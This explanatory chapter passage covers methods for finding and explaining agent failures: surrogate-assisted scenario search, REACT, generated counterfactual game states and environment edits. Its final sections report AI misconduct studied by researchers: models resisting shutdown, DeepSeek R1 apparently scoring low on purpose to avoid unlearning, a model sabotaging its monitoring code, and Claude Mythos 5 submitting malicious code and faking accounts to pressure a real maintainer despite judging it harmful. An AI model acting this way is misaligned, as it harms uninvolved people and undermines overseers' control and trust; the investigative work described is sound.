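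Another way to save time is to run fewer simulations. DSAGE, short for Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments, trains a neural network to predict the objective and the values on the axes. The predictors described earlier learned from the agent's training record, whereas this network learns from scenarios that the search itself selects:

1. Fill an archive using the network's predictions instead of simulations.
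2. Choose a sample of scenarios from this predicted archive and run the real agent in them.
3. Add the results to a second archive, which contains only real outcomes, and to the network's training data.
4. Retrain the network, empty the predicted archive and return to step 1.

At first, the predicted archive is full of scenarios that the network wrongly predicts to be extreme. Running the agent in these scenarios provides the data needed to correct those errors.

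Nikolaidis reports that this substantially improved the quality and variety of the scenarios found for reinforcement learning agents in mazes and for planning agents in two video games. Good results also required the network to predict how often the agent would visit each square. Emptying the predicted archive also mattered, because the search tended to fill different cells of the real archive after each retraining.

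In a later application, a person labeled packages while a robot stamped them. One possible axis for such a task is the highest probability that the robot gives to a wrong guess about the person's next package. This axis separates failures where the robot misunderstood the person from those where it understood correctly, and the search found both kinds. In one scenario, the person moved too fast for the robot to infer their goal, and both went for the same package. In another, the robot guessed correctly, but its joints could barely reach the packages, so it had to replan its movement.

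### Ten runs from different starting points

An archive may contain more than 1,500 rollouts, far too many to watch. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) searches directly for a small set of varied rollouts, usually ten. It changes only the agent's starting position and, in one experiment, the target.

Their program encodes each starting position as a string of bits and evolves a population of these positions. In each generation, it creates new positions by combining the strings of high-scoring ones and flipping single bits in others. It then runs the agent from the new positions and keeps the ten positions with the highest scores. After 40 generations, it shows the rollouts from the ten remaining positions.

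The score of a rollout τ depends on three quantities:

- **Local diversity, Dₗ(τ):** the share of all positions in the environment that the rollout visits.
- **Certainty, C(τ):** the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took.
- **Global diversity, D_g(τ):** the distance between the rollout's path and the most similar path in the set, divided by the greatest possible distance between two positions.

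To measure the distance between two paths, the program takes every position on each path, finds the nearest position on the other, and averages these distances. The score, or fitness, is:

F(τ) = D_g(τ) + minₜ √[(Dₗ(τ) − Dₗ(t))² + (C(τ) − C(t))²]

where *t* runs over the other rollouts in the set. Suppose a new rollout has a global diversity of 0.2, a local diversity of 0.1 and a certainty of 0.6. If the closest of the others in local diversity and certainty has values of 0.1 and 0.9, the second term is 0.3 and the fitness is 0.5. With a certainty of 0.88, the fitness would be only 0.22.

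Altmann and colleagues say they want rollouts with low certainty, but their formula rewards rollouts whose certainty differs from the rest of the set. A high-certainty rollout therefore scores higher when the others have low certainty. This is probably better for reviewers, who should also see where the agent is certain.

Altmann and colleagues tested REACT on an agent that crosses an empty grid to a target. They trained it from a single starting position, from which it reached the target, and stopped training early. The agent also mostly succeeded from random starting positions, while REACT produced a more even range of outcomes, including failures. The agent sometimes stands still, a behavior they considered very interesting, and random positions did not always reveal it.

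Altmann and colleagues also compared three versions of a robot arm, trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps. In the training setup, the average reward rose slightly with longer training, from −1.8 to −1.6, and random starting positions showed no useful difference either. With REACT's scenarios, the rewards varied more the longer the arm had trained, and the median fell. They think the later versions had probably adapted too closely to the training task, though someone choosing by the training reward would have picked the version trained longest.

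A follow-up paper, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), scores whole sets of rollouts using a measure called fidelity. Fidelity measures how far the total rewards in a set are from their average, with longer rollouts counting for more, so a set of ten identical rollouts scores 0.

| Agent | REACT | Search for fidelity itself | Random starts |
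|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes | 2.13 | 0.29 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.37 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

REACT beat random starts in the two grids and with the least trained arm but scored below them for the other two arms. By 150,000 steps, the arm succeeded from almost everywhere, so there was little variety left to find. Global diversity alone did slightly better than REACT's full formula in the empty grid and also beat it for the least trained arm.

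A high fidelity score shows that the rewards in a set vary widely, but not that a person who watches the set can predict the agent. Altmann and colleagues left usefulness to people out of their 2024 study because they considered it task-specific, and the follow-up didn't test it either.

For the delivery robot, REACT would probably start some runs in the northeast room and show the robot circling there without anyone having to lock a door. But since the robot would start there, the reviewer wouldn't learn what could bring it to that room during a real delivery.

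### One worst case or a map

A single worst case is quick to watch and may be enough for a developer who needs to fix a bug, but it can also be useless. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that the worst scenario for the joystick robot is a person who constantly steers the wrong way. This scenario is easy to find but unlikely in practice, and it doesn't help anyone decide how much imprecision the robot can tolerate.

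A tester can answer that question with an archive. Suppose the tester keeps the southwest door open and searches for slow deliveries, using the number of people in the room and the gap between the furniture as the archive's axes. Each cell records the longest delivery time found, in seconds, and 120 means that the parcel never arrived.

| Gap between furniture | No people | One or two people | Three or more people |
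|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.5 m | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 41 | 55 | 120 |
| Under 1 m | 48 | 120 | 120 |

The robot can handle a narrow gap or a crowd but not both. A reviewer who saw only the worst case might blame the crowd alone and expect the robot to fail in a spacious room full of people. Nikolaidis found a similar boundary in an archive for the joystick task. Once the objects were far enough apart, the robot always finished in time, no matter how imprecisely the person steered.

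Like a count of failures, the map doesn't show how often the robot fails in real use. Each cell keeps only the slowest delivery found, so its number doesn't represent a typical one. In the archive for two bottles, a failure with a nearly perfect user means that the robot fails with some arrangement of bottles at that distance, though it may handle most others.

Because each cell keeps only the worst scenario, one kind of failure can also hide the others. If the search could lock the southwest door, it would find a locked-door failure for every combination of furniture and people, and all nine cells would show 120. The tester would have to keep the door open, as in this example, or make the door's state a third axis.

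Watching every run in the two-bottle archive would take a little over three hours, because the objective was the length of each run and the objectives sum to 11,216 seconds. Fontaine and Nikolaidis looked at the map first, then replayed runs from different regions, including the one where the robot failed even though the user steered almost perfectly.

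## Using generative models to create states the agent has not met

The searches described so far change settings in a simulator, such as the position of a wall or the strength of a gust. But many agents act on images, and the tester may have no convenient settings to change. An Atari game, for example, has no setting that places an enemy next to the player's submarine. The tester can instead train a generative model, a neural network that learns from recorded images to produce new ones, and search the new images for any that make the agent respond unusually.

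### Why changing pixels directly fails

Starting with random noise and adjusting every pixel to raise the agent's Q-value for some action is simpler than using a generative model, but Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) found in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that it produces meaningless pictures. Their Atari agents receive images of 84 by 84 pixels, and nearly every combination of those 7,056 pixel values looks like noise. The agent's network assigns very high Q-values to some of these noisy images. The search therefore ends at a "fooling example", an image with a high Q-value that looks nothing like the game.

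Standard remedies from image classification, such as blurring the image or randomly rotating and cropping it during the search, did not help. Rupprecht and colleagues think the features the agents' networks learn are too simple to reconstruct a typical frame.

### Training the generator

They trained a variant of a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a point in a latent space, here with 100 dimensions, and the decoder turns a point back into an image. Small steps in the latent space tend to lead from one plausible image to another. Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

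L(s) = Lₚ(s) + η Lₐ(s) + λ KL(f(s), N(0, I))

- **Lₚ, the picture:** the squared difference between the original image *s* and the decoder's copy, with more weight on pixels that strongly affect the agent's choice.
- **Lₐ, the agent's response:** the squared difference between the agent's outputs, such as its Q-values, for the original and for the copy.
- **KL, the latent space:** a penalty that grows as the encoder's output f(s) departs from a standard normal distribution. It makes a random draw from that distribution likely to decode to a plausible image.

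The constants η and λ weight the last two parts. The weighting in Lₚ matters because the ball in Pong covers only a few pixels. An ordinary autoencoder can leave the ball out with almost no increase in reconstruction error, although the agent cannot play without it.

To check the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play while seeing only the decoder's copies of the frames. These are the average scores over 20 runs:

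| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Copies, ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Copies, Lₚ only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Copies, full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

With the full loss, the agents played Pong and Atlantis as well as they did with real frames. In Q\*bert the score fell by half, so the generated frames must have lost something the agent needed. A tester should be more careful about drawing conclusions from generated frames in that game.

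### Searching the latent space

The search then looks for a point *x* in the latent space with low energy:

E(x) = T(q) + α R(x)

Here *q* is the list of Q-values the agent gives to the image decoded from *x*, and T is a target function the tester chooses. R(x), weighted by α, is again the KL penalty that keeps the search where the decoder produces plausible images. The program starts from a random point and lowers E by gradient descent. This requires gradients from the agent's network, so the tester can no longer treat the agent as a black box.

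| What the tester wants to see | T to minimize |
|---|---|
| A state where turning left looks very good | −q_left |
| A state where every action looks bad | smax(q) |
| A state where one action looks good and another bad | smin(q) − smax(q) |

(The paper prints the last target with the opposite sign, which suits maximizing.) The function smax is a smooth version of the maximum:

smax(q) = Σᵢ qᵢ e^(βqᵢ) / Σᵢ e^(βqᵢ)

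It is an average in which high values count for much more than low ones. For Q-values of 2 and 0, it gives 1.76 when β is 1 and 1.99 when β is 3. If even the highest value is low, every action looks bad. Smin approximates the minimum in the same way.

### A submarine without air and a car among pedestrians

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues generated images that gave that action a high Q-value. If the agent had learned to surface for air, an almost empty oxygen meter should have appeared mainly in the images for moving up, but it appeared in the images for all the other actions as well. When they ran the agent in the real game, it died mostly from suffocation, not from collisions.

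This flaw was common, so watching a few ordinary games to the end would also have revealed it. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that a person could have found it in the 10,000 frames used to train the generator, but point out that reviewing a handful of generated images is much quicker.

They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated states where the agent rated every action as bad. The 16 images they show contain other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none shows the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people is bad. When they moved it to a version of the simulator where pedestrians cross while looking at their phones, it ran into them.

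The test with distracted pedestrians showed that the agent was at fault. The missing images alone could not have shown this, because the generator learns from frames that the agent encounters, and with careful pedestrians these would rarely, if ever, show a person right in front of a moving car. The generator might therefore have been unable to produce such an image even for an agent that did avoid people.

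To check whether the model was copying training frames, Rupprecht and colleagues compared each image it generated for the driving simulator with the most similar training frame and counted the pixels that differed by at least 25 percent. More than a tenth of the pixels differed in 99 percent of the images, more than a fifth in 73 percent, and more than three tenths in 16 percent. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed, which is a lot for scenes that share the same road, buildings and sky. But a blurred building also changes many pixels, so the count doesn't show how many images contain a new traffic situation.

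### The smallest change that alters the action

A generator can also show what would have to be different at a particular moment for the agent to act differently. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) introduced counterfactual states in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. A counterfactual state is an image that differs as little as possible from the original but makes the agent choose another action. In one example from Space Invaders, removing an enemy changes the agent's action from moving left and shooting to moving right.

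Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, describe the method in more detail. They divide the agent's network in two. The first part, A, turns an image *s* into 256 numbers, and the second part, π, turns these numbers into a probability for each action. Around the agent they train four more components:

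- **Encoder E** compresses the image into 16 numbers.
- **Discriminator D** tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers. Training rewards the encoder for making this impossible, so the 16 numbers come to describe the scene without the details that determine the action.
- **Generator G** redraws the image from the 16 numbers and a set of action probabilities.
- **A Wasserstein autoencoder**, with encoder E_w and decoder D_w, compresses the agent's 256 numbers into 128 and back. Its latent space has fewer gaps where points decode to something unrealistic.

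Without the discriminator, the generator could redraw the image from the encoder's output alone, and changing the action probabilities would have no effect on the image.

To find a counterfactual for action a′, the program looks for the point *z* in the Wasserstein latent space that minimizes

‖z − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z), a′))

The first term is the squared distance from the original state. The second falls as the agent becomes more likely to choose a′. Raising that probability from 10 to 90 percent lowers the second term from −0.1 to −2.3, so the move reduces the total if it adds less than 2.2 to the squared distance. The program converts the resulting point into action probabilities, and the generator uses them to redraw the original scene. Olson and colleagues did not simply set the probability of a′ to 1 because the agent seldom produces such extreme probabilities and the images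 could look unrealistic.

### Could viewers spot the flawed agent?

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 non-experts in machine learning to rate how real 30 Space Invaders images looked, on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. They report that the difference between real frames and counterfactual states was not statistically significant, though a gap of almost a full point suggests that people noticed a difference. The same people rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. The rating rose for 15, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7, which could easily be chance.

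The 2021 study had a more objective test. Olson and colleagues trained one normal Space Invaders agent and one that could not see its own ship. The two had almost the same average score, and the flaw was hard to notice from watching them play. Sixty people, in two groups of 30, played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one they thought was malfunctioning and what it couldn't see. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and marked which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to in each one. Each explanation showed the original image, a changed image in which the agent would act differently, and a picture highlighting the differences. After seeing a tally of their answers, participants again said which agent they thought was malfunctioning.

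One group saw generated counterfactual states. The other saw real frames, chosen from 25 million recorded frames as the closest matches in which the agent had taken a different action.

| | Generated images | Closest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the flawed agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

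Nobody in either group had identified the flaw from the videos alone. Someone guessing both answers would be right 12.5 percent of the time, so the real frames barely helped. Even 25 million frames often included no close match, and the chosen frame might differ in the number of enemies, the ship's position and much else. In the generated images for the flawed agent, the ship always stayed in the same position, because its position did not affect what that agent did.

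This is strong evidence that people can use generated images to find an object that an agent ignores. However, the task suited the method well, because people knew that one agent had a faulty sensor, chose the missing object from a list of four, and only had to notice what never changed. Olson and colleagues chose not to ask people to predict the agent's next action, because earlier research had found this very difficult in such games.

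### Newer generators and a test with Pacman

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler approach based on image translation, which can turn a horse into a zebra without changing the background. It treats all images where the agent goes left as one category and those where it goes right as another, and trains a network to translate between them. The training rewards images that look real, belong to the requested category, and can be translated back into the original. The method needs only recorded images and actions, not access to the inside of the agent's network.

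In their tests on Pacman and Space Invaders, agents took the requested action on 46 to 70 percent of the new images, depending on the agent, compared with 17 to 28 percent for Olson and colleagues' method. An image that fails this test is misleading if its caption says the agent would take the requested action, such as turning right.

Huber and colleagues then tested whether people could identify the goals of three Pacman agents. One was rewarded most for eating blue ghosts, one only for eating power pills, and one only for staying alive. People saw five moments from each agent's games and picked the objects that mattered most to it, scoring up to one point per agent. The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 points out of 3, compared with 1.18 for the 28 who saw counterfactual images from the older method and 1.65 for the 23 who saw images from the new one. Each group started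 with 30 people, but the researchers excluded those who never looked at a counterfactual, answered nonsensically or rushed. The group without counterfactuals lost nobody, so removing the least attentive people from the other two groups may account for some of the difference.

The better understanding didn't help people choose between agents. The three groups did about equally well at judging which agent would score more points or survive longer. This required knowing which behaviors earn points or prolong survival in the game, as well as what each agent pursues. The ghost-avoiding agent survived about nine times as long as the ghost-eating one but scored less than half as many points. People were also no more satisfied with the new images than with no counterfactuals, and some complained about visual artifacts.

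Many agents receive the last four frames so that they can detect movement, but Huber and colleagues generate one frame and repeat it four times. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) generates all four frames and uses a saliency map to restrict the changes to the pixels that most affect the agent. On a simulated highway, its images led the agent to choose the requested action about 99 percent of the time or more, compared with 74 to 78 percent for Huber and colleagues' method. In Ms. Pacman, its images led to the requested action only about 40 percent of the time.

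They also found that a high success rate can be misleading. Olson and colleagues' method reached 100 percent for two of three agents in both Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, but it did so by producing the same scenes repeatedly. Such images reliably change the agent's action but explain nothing about the original moment. Samadi and colleagues did not test their own images on people.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that explain an agent through counterfactual states. Three of them generate these states with adversarial networks like those above.

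### Editing what a real robot sees

General-purpose image and video models have since made it possible to create new states without training a generator for each environment. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, took camera images from a robot arm that picks up objects and had an image-editing model change them according to written instructions, such as adding a person close to the table. They then predicted how often the arm would succeed:

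1. Edit 100 images for each change, such as blue lighting or a different table height.
2. Measure how far each edited image is from the training images in the policy's internal representation.
3. Flag those beyond a threshold, set so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the arm's ordinary failure rate.
4. Predict a success rate of one minus the flagged share. If 70 of 100 images are flagged, the prediction is 30 percent.

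They checked the predictions for twelve changes and two policies in more than 500 trials with the real arm. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. For the first policy, the method correctly predicted that changing the table height would do much more harm than having a person stand nearby. Changing the height by a few centimeters cut the success rate from about 65 to about 10 percent, while the person made almost no difference. A reviewer might well have guessed the opposite, since the training data included many object positions.

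Video models can generate what happens after the robot moves, which edited still images don't show. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) ran robot policies inside a video model, including in unfamiliar scenes and in tests designed to provoke unsafe behavior. They compared the results with more than 1,600 real-world trials of eight versions of the policy, and report that the video model accurately predicted which versions would do better.

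Developers make similar claims about world models for driving. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several, including Waymo's claim that it can simulate a recorded drive along a different route. A video of such a drive can look convincing even if the other drivers would have reacted differently.

Editing can also test the reason that a model gives for its action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes removing from the camera images the object that a driving model names as its reason, then running the model again to see whether its explanation or its path changes. (Testers can make such changes in the simulator itself when they have one.)

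### When the picture is impossible

The main objection to all these methods is that a generated state may be one the agent could never encounter. One of Olson and colleagues' images for Seaquest contains two submarines, which never occurs in the training data. The survey shows a generated Ms. Pacman image in which Ms. Pacman is missing, and Samadi and colleagues found that older methods moved cars off the road and drew two paddles in Pong. An agent's response to such an image is weak evidence of what it will do in the game. The agent may also be responding to a smudge in the image, in which case the reviewer blames it for an error the generator made.

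Olson and colleagues answer that an explanation may not need perfect images to be useful. Their user study supports this, since people learned more from slightly flawed images than from real frames. But the participants were looking for an object that the agent ignored, which they could find even in a slightly blurry image. Someone who wants to know whether a car will brake needs to be sure that the scene could happen.

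Filtering removes some of the bad images. Majumdar and colleagues generate four versions of each edit and have a vision-language model choose the best or reject them all. Even so, shadows don't follow the new lighting, and an object added to the views from two cameras may have a different shape in each. The method also can't represent changes that a camera can't see, such as a heavier object.

When the rules of the environment are known, a program can check whether generated states obey them. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, did this for an agent that moves bicycles between the stations of a simulated bike-sharing system. They checked three rules, including that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. Of the states from a version of Huber and colleagues' generator, 82 percent obeyed all three rules,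 compared with 100 percent for methods that search only among states the agent can reach through valid actions. Once trained, the generator took less than a millisecond per state, while the other methods took from 35 seconds to more than three minutes. Gajcin and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses the generator filter its states carefully. They did not test whether the explanations help people, and a state that obeys all three rules may still be unreachable.

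The most convincing answer is to use generated images only to suggest possible failures, then confirm those failures in the environment, as Rupprecht and colleagues did with the submarine and the distracted pedestrians. This check can expose false alarms, but it can't find failures in situations the generator never depicts. If a tester trained a generator on the delivery robot's ordinary camera images, the generator would learn the southwest route in detail but would have no training images of the northeast room, where the robot gets lost.

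## Changing one feature of the environment to test an explanation

A reviewer who watches a failure usually forms an explanation, but several explanations may fit the same clip. A driving agent that hits a pedestrian may not have recognized a person, or may never have learned to avoid people. To find out which is right, a tester can change a feature of the environment for which the two explanations predict different behavior, then run the agent again. More clips of the same accident won't help if both explanations predict them equally well. The image-based counterfactuals of Olson and colleagues show a change that would alter the agent's action. Here the tester picks the change in advance, because an explanation predicts its effect.

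### Two explanations for a detour

The new version of the delivery robot goes around a harmless doormat that the previous version drove over. One reviewer thinks the robot mistakes the mat for an obstacle. Another remembers that a table stood on that spot during training, and thinks the robot has memorized a curved path. They can test this as follows:

1. Write down what each explanation predicts for several possible edits.
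2. Pick an edit for which the predictions differ.
3. Make only that edit, keeping the furniture, the starting position and the simulator's random numbers the same.
4. Run the robot with and without the edit and compare the two rollouts.

| Edit | If the robot avoids the mat | If it has memorized a path |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mat | Drives straight | Still curves |
| Move the mat two meters along the route | Curves two meters later | Curves at the old spot |
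| Add a second mat in a far corner | No change | No change |

The third edit is useless because both explanations predict the same result. Bayes' rule shows how much the first edit can teach. Suppose the reviewers consider the explanations equally likely, and expect a straight run with 90 percent probability if the robot avoids the mat and 10 percent if it has memorized a path. After a straight run, the odds in favor of the first explanation are:

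odds after = odds before × P(straight | avoids mat) / P(straight | memorized path) = 1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

A second straight run would raise the odds to 81 only if it were independent of the first. A robot that makes no random choices will do the same thing every time in the same room, so the tester should repeat the edit in other layouts.

Even then, the reviewers have only compared two explanations. The robot might avoid anything dark or anything with a raised edge, and either would fit the straight runs. Replacing the mat with a pale one of the same thickness would distinguish between these two possibilities.

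### Editing the state of a game

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used edits to test how much an agent had learned about a game. They built their own version of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player paints the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies, so they could set any part of the game's state. They distinguished states the agent visits under its own policy, states it could reach but doesn't, and states it could never reach. An agent with a general understanding of Amidar should play sensibly in all three kinds.

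Small changes to the game, such as removing an enemy or marking part of the grid as already painted, made the agent play badly, even though nobody had searched for edits that would trick it. A bad move in a state that can't be reached in normal play is fair evidence about what the network has learned, but poor evidence about how often the agent will fail in use.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested explanations that people draw from saliency maps. In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, such a map may highlight a tunnel through the wall. One possible explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel to a new position, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, it often did not.

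*Exploratory Not Explanatory* also describes an experiment that changed the score displayed in Amidar, because saliency maps had suggested that the agent was using it. The changes affected how well the agent played, but how strongly the maps highlighted the score was only weakly related to the size of the effect. The paper concludes that saliency maps are a reasonable source of explanations, but that those explanations still need to be tested separately.

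### Making the game easier

A saliency map can mislead even when it highlights all the right objects. In Pong, maps of one common type of agent highlight the ball and both paddles. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so an agent could work out the ball's height from that paddle. In ordinary games, this would look the same as following the ball.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe an edit that distinguishes between the two explanations. The code of the original Atari games isn't public, so they change values in memory while the game runs. Their program reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving toward the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, which makes the opponent stand still. The ball moves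 as before, so an agent that follows the ball should play just as well, but agents play worse when the opponent behaves differently or is invisible.

This edit is part of HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most of them make the game easier, since a lower score in a harder game may show only that the game is harder. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a highway, all the cars are parked. In one variation of Kangaroo, the player no longer has to dodge monkeys and coconuts.

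Delfosse and colleagues tested ten types of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. They used a scale on which random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1. These are some of the average drops:

| Agent | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| DQN, a standard network that learns Q-values from the screen | 1.3 |
| PPO, a standard method that trains the policy directly | 1.2 |
| IMPALA, with a more complex network | 0.5 |
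| SCoBots, which choose actions from a description of the objects on the screen | 0.2 |

The IMPALA agents still beat the expert level on average. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames per second. The 128 human participants each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Delfosse and colleagues report that people adapted far better than the agents.

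The drops are strong evidence that the agents had not learned skills that carry over to an easier game, but weaker evidence that they relied on any particular shortcut. An agent may play badly on a highway full of parked cars because the scene looks unfamiliar, even if it never relied on the cars' movement. The tester could check this by making an equally unfamiliar but irrelevant change, such as changing the color of the roadside. If the score falls just as far, reliance on the cars' movement probably isn't the explanation.

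### Searching for the change that removes the surprise

Sometimes a reviewer is surprised and has no explanation to test. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches for one. The reviewer first states what they expected the agent to do, at least in some states. The program then changes a model of the environment, for example by removing a condition for an action or making a random outcome certain. It trains the agent in the changed environment and checks whether the agent now does what the reviewer expected. If it does, the change is the explanation. Otherwise, the program tries other changes and combinations of changes.

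Suppose the delivery robot detours to a charging point, and a reviewer who doesn't know about its battery expected it to drive straight to the desk. The program removes a table and retrains the robot, but the robot still detours. When the program instead removes the battery limit, the retrained robot drives straight. The program can now report that the robot detours because its battery is limited.

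The search takes a lot of computation because it requires retraining. With ten possible changes, there are 10 single changes, 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so trying them all would take 175 rounds of training. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore propose ways to search more efficiently.

Retraining also changes what the test explains. In the tests on Pong and Amidar, the policy stayed fixed, so the results showed what that particular network responds to. Retraining the robot shows why training in this environment leads to a detour. The existing robot might keep visiting the charging point even with an unlimited battery, because it learned to go there during training. A reviewer who wants to predict that robot's behavior should also run it, without retraining, in the changed building.

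### Why did the language model do it?

Disputes about why a language-model agent acted as it did are often about its motive. In a 2026 post on the AI research website Alignment Forum, Gerson and Aditya imagine a company that catches its model adding a security flaw to the code that monitors it. The model may have misunderstood its instructions or tried to undermine oversight, and the company would have to respond very differently in each case.

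In an experiment by Palisade Research, models resisted being shut down. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, but they might also have been unsure whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Instructions that put shutdown first should end the resistance if the cause was uncertainty, but not if it was a strong drive for self-preservation. With those instructions the resistance vanished, even when the model was told that it would be wiped and replaced. This is strong evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, although a weak one might also yield to a clear instruction.

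Gerson and Aditya built more than 20 test environments and drew up five principles for designing them. The behavior should have several plausible causes, and it shouldn't be something anyone would expect from the agent's training. The instructions should have only one sensible reading. Nothing in the environment should hint at the misbehavior, and the situation should be one that could really occur. They argue that without these precautions, investigators often end up explaining a flaw in the environment.

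One environment gives a model an arithmetic test and a document saying that if it scores above 50 percent, its developers will not deploy it and will make it unlearn what it knows. DeepSeek R1, which can score nearly 100 percent, scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs. Although R1 seemed to be failing on purpose to protect itself, in its written reasoning it often quoted a sentence saying that the developers wanted to determine whether they could deploy it. It concluded that they wanted a low score.

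Gerson and Aditya tried two versions edited to make the developers' wishes clearer. The rate of low scores fell to 6.5 percent in one and 4.2 percent in the other, close to the rate at which R1 fails by mistake. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6 percent to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores.

The edits don't fully support that conclusion, because each version changed several things at once. Both removed the sentence about deployment and made the document longer. The first also told models to ignore the section on consequences, while the second moved the consequences into a list of past changes at the end. Even a model trying to protect itself might have scored well if it overlooked the threat or believed it no longer applied.

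Testing every combination of the first version's three changes would take 2³ = 8 versions, including the original. Running each version 100 times, for 800 runs in total, would show what each change does alone and whether it matters only in combination with another. A simpler test would leave the document unchanged and tell the model in its instructions that the developers want the highest possible score. R1 should then score well if it was confused, but at least some of the low scores should remain if it was protecting itself, because the threat is as prominent as before.

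### Replaying an attack with different facts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test. Nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

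The model had referred to its targets as "personas", which suggests that it attacked them because it believed they were simulated. But it might have attacked them even if it had believed they were real, as long as this seemed to help with the task. If the first explanation is right, evidence that the maintainer is real should stop the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI in a simulation:

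1. They stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted its malicious code.
2. They had the model's work so far condensed into a summary, as usually happens when a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 edits to the summary. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and others that the attack would affect real people or wouldn't help with the task.
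4. They let the model continue from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access invented the results of its actions.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was outside the permitted scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Preparing an attack counted as continuing it. By the rule of three, the true rate is above about 88 percent with 95 percent confidence.

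When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section that told the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit order had a large effect even though the facts had not, but the model should not have needed the order.

These results are hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about the maintainer, but they don't rule one out. The edits changed what the summary stated, and the model may have stopped believing it. Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the model after every turn of the runs with all 16 edits, and it said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. Another model judged whether anything in those runs linked the maintainer to the test, and found supporting evidence in only one of the 25.

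Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons. In 90 percent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data and could not check.

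Their 16 edits changed many things at once, as Gerson and Aditya's did, but that is less of a problem here. If behavior changes after several edits, the tester can't tell which one was responsible, but if it stays the same, probably none of them mattered, unless two had opposite effects that canceled out.

#### When the edit comes too late

Anthropic ran its own replays and found that an edit could make a large difference if it came early. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13 percent. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself 2 percent of the time, and only 5 percent when the transcript showed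 it was dealing with real developers.

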